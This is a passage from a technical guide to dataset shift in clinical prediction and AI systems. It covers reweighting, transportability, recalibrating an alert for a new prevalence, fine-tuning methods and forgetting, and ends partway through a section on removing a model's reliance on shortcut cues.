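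| Human oversight | One nurse watches one or two patients | One nurse watches many | Evidence that staff catch the alert's mistakes |

Differences in instruments are easy to overlook. *Shift Happens*, by Halamka and Cerrato, describes a vendor's program for detecting strokes on CT scans. The Mayo Clinic ran it on scans from ten patients known to have had a stroke, and it detected the stroke in one. Mayo's physicists had cut the radiation dose to 25% of the industry standard, which changed the amount of noise in the images, and the vendor had not trained the program on such images. Comparing the patients' ages and diagnoses would not have revealed this. Finlayson's *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a commercial melanoma detector that was tested on the same lesions with different surgical pen marks on the skin. The rate at which it correctly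 cleared harmless lesions varied by up to 40% depending on the marks.

The definition of an outcome can change even when no one modifies the system. After the US government's health insurance agency introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to the supplement, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. Earlier tests of a model against the old codes would have measured its performance on a different and sicker group.

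Several rows of the sheet often change together. An algorithm for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. The developer can't tell from these two numbers which of the changes caused the drop.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians sort these differences by what stays the same. Here x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient deteriorates. In the old setting, p(x) is how common each set of measurements is, and p(y) is how common each outcome is. p(y|x) is the risk for patients with particular measurements, and p(x|y) is the pattern of measurements among patients with a particular outcome. The same quantities in the new setting are q(x), q(y), q(y|x) and q(x|y). The products p(x) × p(y|x) and p(y)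 × p(x|y) are equal, and both describe how common each combination of measurements and outcome is.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the main kinds of shift side by side:

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). The ward's patients are older, say, but a patient with given measurements runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). Fewer patients deteriorate, but those who do have the same pattern of measurements as before, and so do those who don't.
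- Concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), but q(x) = p(x). The patients look the same on paper, but the same measurements now carry a different risk.

Different evidence remains valid under each kind of shift. An alert's sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom it raises an alarm, and its specificity is the share of other patients for whom it does not. Both depend only on p(x|y), so they still hold under label shift. A risk estimate that was correct for every set of measurements remains correct under covariate shift, because it depends on p(y|x). Under concept shift, none of these measures can be relied on, and a hospital that monitors only the inputs will not detect the change.

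Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alert because it was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues blame COVID-19, which changed both the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that causes of shift occur together more often than not. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies one combination, a label shift and a covariate shift one after the other, in either order, partly because critics have found each assumption alone too narrow for common tasks.

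### The hospital alert when fewer patients deteriorate

Suppose the alert had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in intensive care, where 10% of patients deteriorated during the test. At that prevalence, 47% of alarms would be correct.

On the ward only 1% deteriorate. If this is a pure label shift, the share of correct alarms falls to 7.5%. The general formula is:

share of alarms correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

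But sensitivity may change too. Where a condition is rarer, the people who have it are often less severely ill, and tests tend to miss a larger share of them while correctly clearing a larger share of healthy people. The first two rows below give the counts behind the 47% and the 7.5%, and the last two show how such changes could affect the ward.

| Per 1,000 patients | Correct alarms | False alarms | Patients missed | Alarms correct |
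|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 10%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |
| Prevalence 1%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Prevalence 1%, sensitivity 60%, specificity 90% | 6 | 99 | 4 | 5.7% |
| Prevalence 1%, sensitivity 60%, specificity 95% | 6 | about 50 | 4 | 11% |

When sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the number of missed patients doubles, but the total number of alarms only falls from 107 to 105, so nurses would not notice the change. If specificity rises at the same time, a larger share of alarms is correct than the hospital expected, and managers might conclude that the alert is doing better than planned. The hospital therefore has to look for deteriorating patients who triggered no alarm, as well as check the alarms it received.

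### Reweighting the old test results

Importance weighting generalizes this kind of calculation. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. An analyst counts each of the old test cases, whose outcomes are known, more or less heavily so that together they resemble the new setting. The weight of a case is how common its kind is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the old one.

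Under label shift, the weight depends only on the outcome and equals q(y)/p(y). For the alert, each patient who deteriorated gets a weight of 1% ÷ 10% = 0.1, and each patient who did not gets 99% ÷ 90% = 1.1. The 80 correct alarms then count as 8 and the 90 false ones as 99, as in the table.

Under covariate shift, the weight is q(x)/p(x). An analyst can calculate it from inputs alone, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains, so the analyst need not wait for outcomes in the new setting. For example, an old test might cover 800 patients under 70, with errors for 5% of them, and 200 patients aged 70 or older, with errors for 20%, giving an overall error rate of 8%. If 60% of the new patients are 70 or older, each older patient gets a weight of 60% ÷ 20% = 3 and each younger one a weight of 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5. The estimated error rate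 in the new setting is then 14%.

Uneven weights make the estimate less certain because it depends mostly on a few cases. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example it is 500, so the 1,000 weighted patients give an estimate roughly as precise as 500 unweighted ones would. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for using this number to judge whether the weights are stable.

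The method becomes unreliable when the old data contain few or no cases of a kind that is common in the new setting. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) describes how a few observations then receive very large weights, making the estimate vary widely by chance. A breast-imaging study, *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, used one dataset in which 447 of 449 masses were malignant. To apply those results to a hospital where half the masses are benign, an analyst would have to give each of the two benign cases a weight of about 112, leaving an effective sample size of 8. Analysts can cap the largest weights to steady the estimate, but the weighted cases then no longer match the new setting.

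If the old data contain no such cases, the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. For example, reweighting adult patients cannot show how an alert performs on nine-year-olds. A program that doesn't check for this may still output a figure, because it averages over the adults and leaves out the children.

Faulty data cause a different problem. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and examines the case where the population changes and the data are also faulty. If the ward's thermometers read half a degree low, importance weighting treats the patients as cooler than they are. It then gives more weight to patients in the old data who really were cooler, so the estimate describes a cooler population than the one on the ward.

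### When a result can move to another population

Weighting by age is justified only when age is the right variable to weight by, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a step is valid, mainly for the effects of treatments. They call an effect transportable if an analyst can compute it for a new population from experiments in the old one and observations of the new one, without a new experiment.

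The simplest example has a trial in Los Angeles and a target population in New York, where people are older. The diagram has arrows from age to treatment (because older people seek treatment more often), from age to the outcome, and from treatment to the outcome. The analyst then adds a square marked S, which stands for whatever makes the two cities differ, and draws an arrow from it to age. The analyst draws no arrow from S to the outcome, and so assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

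If that holds, the result for New York is:

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age z

Here do(x) means that experimenters assigned the treatment rather than watching who chose it, and the star marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result at each age by the share of New Yorkers of that age. Suppose the treatment saves 2 in 100 people under 60 and 8 in 100 older people, and that a quarter of people in Los Angeles and half of New Yorkers are 60 or over. The treatment then saves 3.5 in 100 people in Los Angeles and 5 in 100 in New York.

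Now suppose nobody recorded age, so the analyst uses language skill, which is related to age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. The two cities differ in language skill. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. If they are the same age but learned the language younger, the right answer is still 3.5, and reweighting would make it wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the analyst can't tell which case applies without knowing why the cities differ.

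Like language skill, many inputs to AI systems are informative in one setting but not in another. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did. An unscheduled blood test at 3 a.m. probably means that a doctor is worried. In a hospital that draws everyone's blood at 3 a.m., the timing says nothing about the patient, and reweighting by order time will not help.

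The diagram also shows where the alert's trial evidence would not carry over. If the ward's response team takes longer to arrive, an arrow runs from S to the outcome, and adjusting for the patients' ages cannot correct the result. The approach can also be used to carry over findings from purely observational studies. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that it still relies on an analyst knowing at least roughly where the populations may differ.

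### An upper limit on the new error

Another line of theory asks how bad the error in a new setting could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for models that sort cases into two classes. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it is:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ × divergence + λ

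The first term on the right is the ordinary test result. The divergence measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that matter to the kind of model in use, and an analyst can estimate it without knowing any new outcomes. In outline, the analyst mixes old and new inputs and trains a second model to tell them apart. If the second model does no better than guessing, the divergence is near 0. If it always succeeds, the divergence is 2, and the limit on the error is at least 100%, which is uninformative.

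The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of that kind can achieve across both settings. It is small only if one model could do both jobs well. Suppose the old error is 8% and half the divergence is 5 percentage points. The new error is then at most 16% if λ is 3 points, but the limit rises to 53%, worse than tossing a coin, if λ is 40 points. If the two settings had identical inputs but opposite correct answers, every model would be wrong about each input in one setting or the other, and λ would reach 100%.

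The old data and the new inputs are not enough to calculate λ, because one of its two terms is an error rate in the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that measuring λ usually takes some labelled data (cases with known outcomes) from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the most relevant case. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moving to a new user, because people largely agree on what spam is. It is much less safe for an alert when intensive care and the ward define deterioration differently.

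Later versions of the bound include a term for how much p(y|x) has changed, but that change is undefined where the old and new inputs don't overlap. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, instead pair old cases with similar new ones and compare the outcomes within each pair. Their bound stays well defined, provided the model's output changes gradually as its inputs change, but estimating the change in outcomes still requires labels from both settings.

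### Checking what stayed the same

All these methods assume that some relation is the same in the old and new settings. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that if the new setting may differ from the old one in any way, estimating performance there is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine an answer. The weak point in practice is the analyst's claim to know which relation stayed fixed. More old data or more unlabelled data from the new setting won't help. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), labelled old cases and unlabelled new inputs place no restriction on the new p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input.

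Such data can sometimes prove an assumption wrong, though. If the alert's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% both carried over, it would sound for between 10% and 80% of patients, whatever the prevalence. If it sounds for 4% of ward patients, the hospital knows without checking any outcomes that at least one of the two rates has changed. An alert rate within the expected range is only weak evidence that both carried over. At a prevalence of 1%, the alert would sound for 10.7% of patients if neither rate had changed, and for 10.5% if only the sensitivity had dropped, to 60%.

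There is a similar check for covariate shift. If the model's risk estimates were right for every kind of patient in the old setting and p(y|x) has not changed, the estimates on the ward should add up to roughly the number of patients who deteriorate there. Hospitals already count deaths and transfers. If the estimates average 3% and 1% of patients deteriorate, something other than the mix of patients has changed. (Correcting the estimates is a separate job.)

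Results from several earlier sites can also show whether a relation tends to hold across sites. The AUC of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely between outside tests. A difference in prevalence alone would not change the AUC except by chance, so the tests must have differed in some other way. Those results should have discouraged anyone from assuming, based on a prevalence calculation, that the model's sensitivity would be the same at another hospital.

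Knowing what causes what helps an analyst decide which kind of shift to assume. Influenza causes fever, so if a winter brings more influenza and nothing else changes, infected people should have much the same pattern of symptoms as before, which is label shift. If a clinic starts taking older patients and age itself raises their risk, covariate shift is more plausible. These arguments depend on how well the analyst has listed what else changed, which is a reason to fill in the comparison sheet first. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* adds that finding no visible difference between two datasets does not rule out a shift.

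The most direct evidence comes from cases in the new setting with known outcomes, including patients who did not trigger the alert. The hospital can use these cases to measure the alert's sensitivity and specificity on the ward. The number of cases it needs depends on how precise the estimates need to be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a recent type of learning method that must either produce an accurate model or reject the new data. Rejecting data is sensible when the inputs are unusual, but it can't detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs looking the same.

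### Reuse, supplement or start again

Si and colleagues suggest that a team which has reviewed the existing tools should choose between adopting one, adapting one and building a new one. The evidence needs its own decision, because a hospital can keep a tool and still have to test it from scratch. It is best to decide separately for each earlier result:

- Reuse the result if nothing that could affect it has changed, or if the analyst can calculate the effect of the change from something measured in the new setting and has evidence that the remaining relation held.
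- Supplement it if the task and the outcome are the same and the inputs overlap, but nobody has checked the relation, or some kinds of patient were rare in the old test. New cases with known outcomes should then come first from the patients about whom the old test says least.
- Start again if the outcome has a new definition, if the new inputs have no counterpart in the old data, or if the output now serves a different decision.

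By this rule, the hospital can reuse its test that the software reads the record system correctly, as long as the ward uses the same system and fields. It has to measure sensitivity and specificity from scratch because both the inputs and the definition of deterioration have changed. If it later moves the alert from one general ward to another with sicker patients, it could recalculate the share of alarms that are correct, using the new ward's prevalence, and supplement the existing sensitivity figure with a sample of local cases.

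The pharmacy chain can reuse less of its earlier testing. Its tests of answers about refunds are no evidence that the assistant can answer correctly whether two medicines are safe to take together, so the chain has to test those answers from scratch. Its test of whether the assistant passes difficult customers to a human is worth extending with cases such as a parent who calmly describes a child's symptoms but omits the most important one.

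## Recalibrating and retraining for the new use

If tests on local cases show that a system is not good enough for the new use, the people responsible can give it new instructions or reference documents, move the threshold at which it acts, recalibrate its probabilities, retrain its last layer, retrain selected layers, add small trainable adapters, fine-tune every weight, or replace the model. These options are listed roughly from least to most invasive. The later ones can repair more kinds of shift, but they usually need more data from the new setting, and less of the earlier testing still applies after them.

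A customer can often make only the first few changes to a commercial product. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* advises radiology departments to test a product on their own patients, adjust its threshold if necessary, and recalibrate it where the product and the law allow.

### New instructions and new thresholds

The pharmacy chain could write a system prompt telling its assistant to ask for a patient's age and other medicines, and connect the assistant to a database of drug interactions. The chain would need enough realistic questions with known answers to test the result, but no training data. This approach works when the model has the necessary skill and lacks only facts or rules, such as a current dosage limit. It is less likely to help a model that can't distinguish dangerous symptoms from harmless ones. The model may also fail to follow an instruction or misread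 a document.

An alert that outputs a probability has no instructions to rewrite, so the cheapest change is to its threshold. If its probabilities are accurate, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed patient)

If a ward considers a missed patient 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert should sound when the predicted risk reaches 1/20, or 5%, whatever the prevalence.

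Developers often choose the threshold that scores best on their own test data, but such thresholds work less well in a new setting. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and then varied how common each diagnosis was, up to a ratio of ten to one. Thresholds tuned on the balanced development images were no longer the best. Recalibrating for the new prevalence and then minimising expected cost reduced the cost of errors by an average of 25%. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

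Sometimes the rule that combines several scores needs changing too. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* describes a system that scores each ten-second stretch of a patient's video. Averaging the scores suits a movement that is always present, while taking the highest suits one that comes in bursts. A clinic can choose these rules using a small group of its own patients, without retraining the model.

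### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

Suppose again that the hospital alert moves from a unit where 10% of patients deteriorate to one where 1% do, and that this is a pure label shift, so p(x|y) has not changed. The correction is easiest in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus itself. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of deteriorating are the odds for the whole population, multiplied by how much more common the patient's measurements are among those who deteriorate than among those who don't. Only the population odds have changed, so the hospital multiplies every patient's predicted odds by:

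(0.01/0.99) ÷ (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.091

A prediction of 50% means odds of 1. The corrected odds are 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091 ÷ 1.091, or about 8%. A prediction of 90% becomes 45%. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUC does not change. A ward that wants to act at a corrected risk of 5% could get the same alerts by leaving the outputs unchanged and setting the alarm threshold at an uncorrected 37%.

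Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, built this correction into a research tool that estimates, before laboratory results arrive, whether an antibiotic will work. A hospital can enter its own resistance rate. To test the correction, the researchers trained models on three medical centres and applied them to a fourth, in 20 combinations of model and centre. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. In the five combinations where prevalence differed by at least 3 points, it fell from 6.1 to 3.7. The test somewhat favoured the method because it used the fourth centre's true resistance rate, which a real hospital would have to estimate from past records.

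A simulation with 40% resistance showed a much larger improvement, from 20 points to 6. But the researchers created the simulation by resampling cases with p(x|y) held fixed, so it shows how well the correction works when its assumption holds.

If the hospital doesn't know the new prevalence, it can estimate it by following up a pilot group of patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes adding the same constant to the log of every patient's odds, chosen so that the average corrected prediction equals the observed rate in the pilot. At a prevalence of 1%, a pilot of 1,000 patients contains only about ten who deteriorate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. An algorithm can also estimate prevalence from the model's outputs without outcome data, but *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and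 Label Budgets* (2026) warns that this is not guaranteed to work if the model was already badly calibrated.

When predictions are also too extreme or too cautious, an analyst can multiply the log odds by a second constant, called the slope. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* gives a statistical test for choosing among no update, a new intercept (the added constant), a new intercept and slope, and a full refit. Small updates are often enough. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. But refitting is necessary when individual measurements have a different effect in the new setting, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out.

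Whichever update the hospital chooses, it should test the result on patients whose data it did not use to make the update. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the model, recalibrating it on one group of patients, setting the threshold, and then testing once on a previously unused group.

### When the prevalence correction is wrong

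Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, separates diagnosis from prognosis. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses, so a new mix of patients usually brings label shift, and it is right to correct the model's probabilities for the new disease rate. In prognosis, characteristics such as age and cholesterol help cause a future heart attack, so a new mix usually brings covariate shift. The original probabilities are then already correct, and the same correction would change a true 50% risk to 8%.

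Van Amsterdam tested this theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 heart-disease models. As predicted, the AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The hospital alert does not fit neatly into either group. It predicts a future event, but a racing pulse can be a symptom of an infection that has already begun. The hospital should therefore compare predictions with outcomes on the ward before multiplying by 0.091. Adjusting for prevalence also cannot correct for the difference between intensive care's definition of deterioration and the ward's.

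Even in diagnosis, sensitivity typically falls along with prevalence, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. A fall in sensitivity means that p(x|y) has changed, which rules out a pure label shift. A real difference in AUC between the two settings also rules one out, according to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), though equal AUCs don't prove a pure label shift.

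The correction also preserves earlier errors in the alert's odds. If the original odds were twice as high as they should have been, the corrected odds will be too. This follows from the derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025).

Recalibration cannot fix a model that no longer ranks patients well. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* tested an eye-disease grader on a second set of images. The grader's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795, and it detected only 35.0% of patients needing referral, down from 92.7%. Its agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.873 to 0.455, and recalibrating with local labels raised it only to 0.583. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* reports AUC losses of 0.2 to 0.3 when breast-screening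 models moved between datasets. A model with losses that large needs to be retrained or replaced.

### Why full fine-tuning can lower accuracy elsewhere

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer weighs the resulting internal features to produce an answer. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new task often gives it a new last layer, with weights that start at random values or zero. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain what can go wrong when training then adjusts all the layers together:

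1. The new last layer gives poor answers at first, so training makes large changes to every layer.
2. These changes alter the internal features of inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. The features of other inputs change less.
3. The last layer settles on weights that suit the altered features.
4. Other inputs still produce something closer to the old features, and the last layer now weighs those wrongly.

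For example, suppose the right answer is always 2 × (a + b), where a and b are two measurements, and the model already computes the useful feature a + b. The last layer only has to learn to multiply by 2. In the fine-tuning data, however, b is always 0. If the multiplier starts at 0 and training adjusts all the weights in very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6a + b. Since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, the model is right whenever b is 0. The weight on b stays at 1 because it has no effect on the error during fine-tuning. For a case with a = 0 and b = 1, the model therefore outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

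If training had adjusted only the last layer, the multiplier would have reached 2 and both kinds of case would be right. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest training the last layer first and then all the layers. Averaged across their image datasets, the three methods compared as follows:

| Layers trained | Accuracy on data like the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
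| Last only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on two of the ten shifted datasets, both of which closely resembled the fine-tuning data. The theory also assumes that the model's original features are good. The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy figures. On one set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only slightly more than those of unfamiliar ones (0.0188 versus 0.0167). Training the last layer first cut both movements to less than a tenth of their size.

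### Averaging weights and retraining selected layers

Another remedy works after fine-tuning has finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the model's weights from before and after, a method they named WiSE-FT:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × fine-tuned weights

"Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models" recommends averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models equally (α = 0.5) when there is no reason to prefer another value. Averaging two separately trained networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, but here the fine-tuned network started from the original. On six shifted datasets, such as satellite and wildlife photographs, the averaged model was 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on data like the fine-tuning data.

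Retraining only the last layer can help when a model relies on a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background matched the bird in all but 240 of 4,795 training images. A standard network was 74.9% accurate on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Yet it had learned what the birds look like, since a similar network was about 94% accurate on its worse type of bird with the backgrounds removed. Retraining the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background had been a useful clue for most pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious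 Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

The best layer to retrain depends on how the new data differ from the old, and it is not always the last. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that retraining the first layers worked best when the raw images had changed, for example through blur or noise. The middle layers were best when familiar categories contained new kinds of object, and the last layer was best when the link between features and answers had changed. On tissue images from a new hospital, where the lighting differed, retraining the first layer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for retraining everything. On satellite images from new regions, retraining the last three layers did best, at 44.9% compared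 with 38.9% for all layers. These gains come from having little new data. With more data, Lee and colleagues expect retraining more layers to help.

### Low-rank adapters and large models

Most of those experiments used image classifiers. Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model takes far more memory, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. As *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* (2026) describes, LoRA freezes most of the model's weights and trains small added matrices. A layer might contain a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of almost 17 million weights. LoRA adds to it the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 trainable weights, less than 1% of the original number.

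The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA protects earlier skills by keeping the original weights frozen. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting of the earlier tasks averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA also learned less, with an average accuracy at the end of 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

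A model trained with LoRA can forget as much as one trained with full fine-tuning when it learns as much. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer medical exam questions it had previously got wrong. With full fine-tuning, the model learned 191 of them and lost 264 of its earlier correct answers. With LoRA, it learned 193 and lost 286. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), training with LoRA taught less than full fine-tuning and caused more forgetting. LoRA saves memory, but a developer who uses it still has to test the model's old skills.

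Where the adapters go seems to matter more. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, ran examples of the new task through a model and put adapters only in the layers that changed the direction of their input most. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the results were:

| | Mathematics | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| LoRA in all layers | 65.8% | 43.8% |
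| LoRA in selected layers | 66.9% | 58.1% |

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that three commonsense tests are a narrow measure of what a model might lose, but other work also supports training only part of a model. *LLaMAX2* (2025) found that training selected layers of an 8-billion-weight model beat full fine-tuning on programming tasks by 0.6 to 4 points. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) achieved substantial learning with minimal forgetting by training only the parts of a model that control which pieces of the input it combines. *Aletheia* (2026), which selects layers by a different rule, mainly saved time. Training was 15% to 28% faster across 14 models, with slightly more forgetting on some of them.

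Weight averaging has worked less consistently on large models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used it to keep a model's solutions varied without losing accuracy. In *MemSFT* (2026), LoRA raised a 14-billion-weight model's biology score from 6.6 to 32.1 but lowered its average on general tests from 83.2 to 73.6. Applying only 40% of the LoRA change brought the general average back to 83.1 but reduced the biology score to 19.1, preserving about half the gain. *CFA* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model that handles images and text, and got better results by keeping the model's internal activity close to its original state during training. *ORBIT* (2026) reported that a single average at the end may fail when forgetting is severe, and had to average repeatedly during training.

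### What large models forget

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers question by question, correcting for lucky guesses, in almost 30 combinations of model and training. Forgetting was low to moderate in most of them, milder than much earlier research had suggested. After instruction training, models forgot the most on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less. Averaging weights did not reliably prevent the losses.

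A model that seems to have forgotten something sometimes still has the knowledge but fails to use it. Harmon and colleagues saw programming models answer a simple factual question and then add unwanted code, and a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The *MemSFT* results fit this pattern. The biology model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 85.7 to 44.0, while its four other general scores fell by about 3 points or less. A developer who tested only knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

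The training method affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training favours those that score well. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills better. Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, and reinforcement learning tends to move them less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reduced forgetting by taking smaller training steps while the model's errors on the new data were still large, usually early in training.

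Developers can also mix general examples into the new training data, a method called replay. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, a model trained on a mix with 50% general text scored only about half a point higher on the old skills than one trained with full fine-tuning alone, and it did somewhat worse on the new ones. The benefit shrank as the training data grew.

### Choosing a method

Replacing the model makes sense when the output has to mean something different, or when retraining cannot restore a useful ranking. Epic's second sepsis model was in effect a replacement, because it used a new definition of sepsis and a new kind of algorithm. The table starts from what has changed because 500 labelled cases could be ample for recalibration but far too few for full fine-tuning.

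| What has changed | Data from the new setting | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Facts or rules, but not the skill needed | Current documents, and test questions with answers | New instructions or reference documents |
| The costs of errors, or the mix of patients (covariate shift) while risk estimates stay accurate | Agreed costs, and enough outcomes to confirm the estimates | New threshold |
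| Prevalence only (label shift) | A good estimate of the new prevalence | Prevalence correction |
| Risks are all too high, too low or too extreme, but the ranking is good | A labelled pilot with enough events | New intercept, then slope |
| A shortcut has stopped working | A small labelled set in which the shortcut does not predict the answer | Retrain the last layer |
| Image quality or equipment | A small labelled set | Retrain the first layers |
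| New kinds of case within the same categories | A small labelled set | Retrain middle or later layers |
| A language model needs a new skill | A larger set of examples, and tests of old skills | LoRA in selected layers |
| The link between inputs and outcomes (concept shift), across many inputs | A large labelled set, and tests of old skills | Full fine-tuning, training any new last layer first |
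| The definition of the outcome, or essential inputs are missing | A large labelled set, or evidence for another model | Replace the model |

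## Removing a system's reliance on the wrong cues

Retraining the last layer can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but only if the developer has labelled cases in which the shortcut does not predict the answer. Without such cases, the developer can instead find and remove the internal features that represent the shortcut. An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as the hospital an X-ray came from.

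### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that models trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays could detect which hospital had taken the image. Suppose a developer combines 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A model that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone would get an AUC of 0.78 on the combined images. Within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance, and it would do no better at a third hospital.

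More data of the same kind may not stop a model from relying on the wrong cues. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) cites Zech's work in noting that the examples of each class sometimes come from different sources. If one hospital supplied every diseased case and another every healthy one, nobody could tell from the labelled images whether the model had learned to recognise the disease or the hospital.

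### Finding the cue inside a model

The work has five steps:

1. Find internal features that might carry the cue.
2. Change them and check that the output changes.
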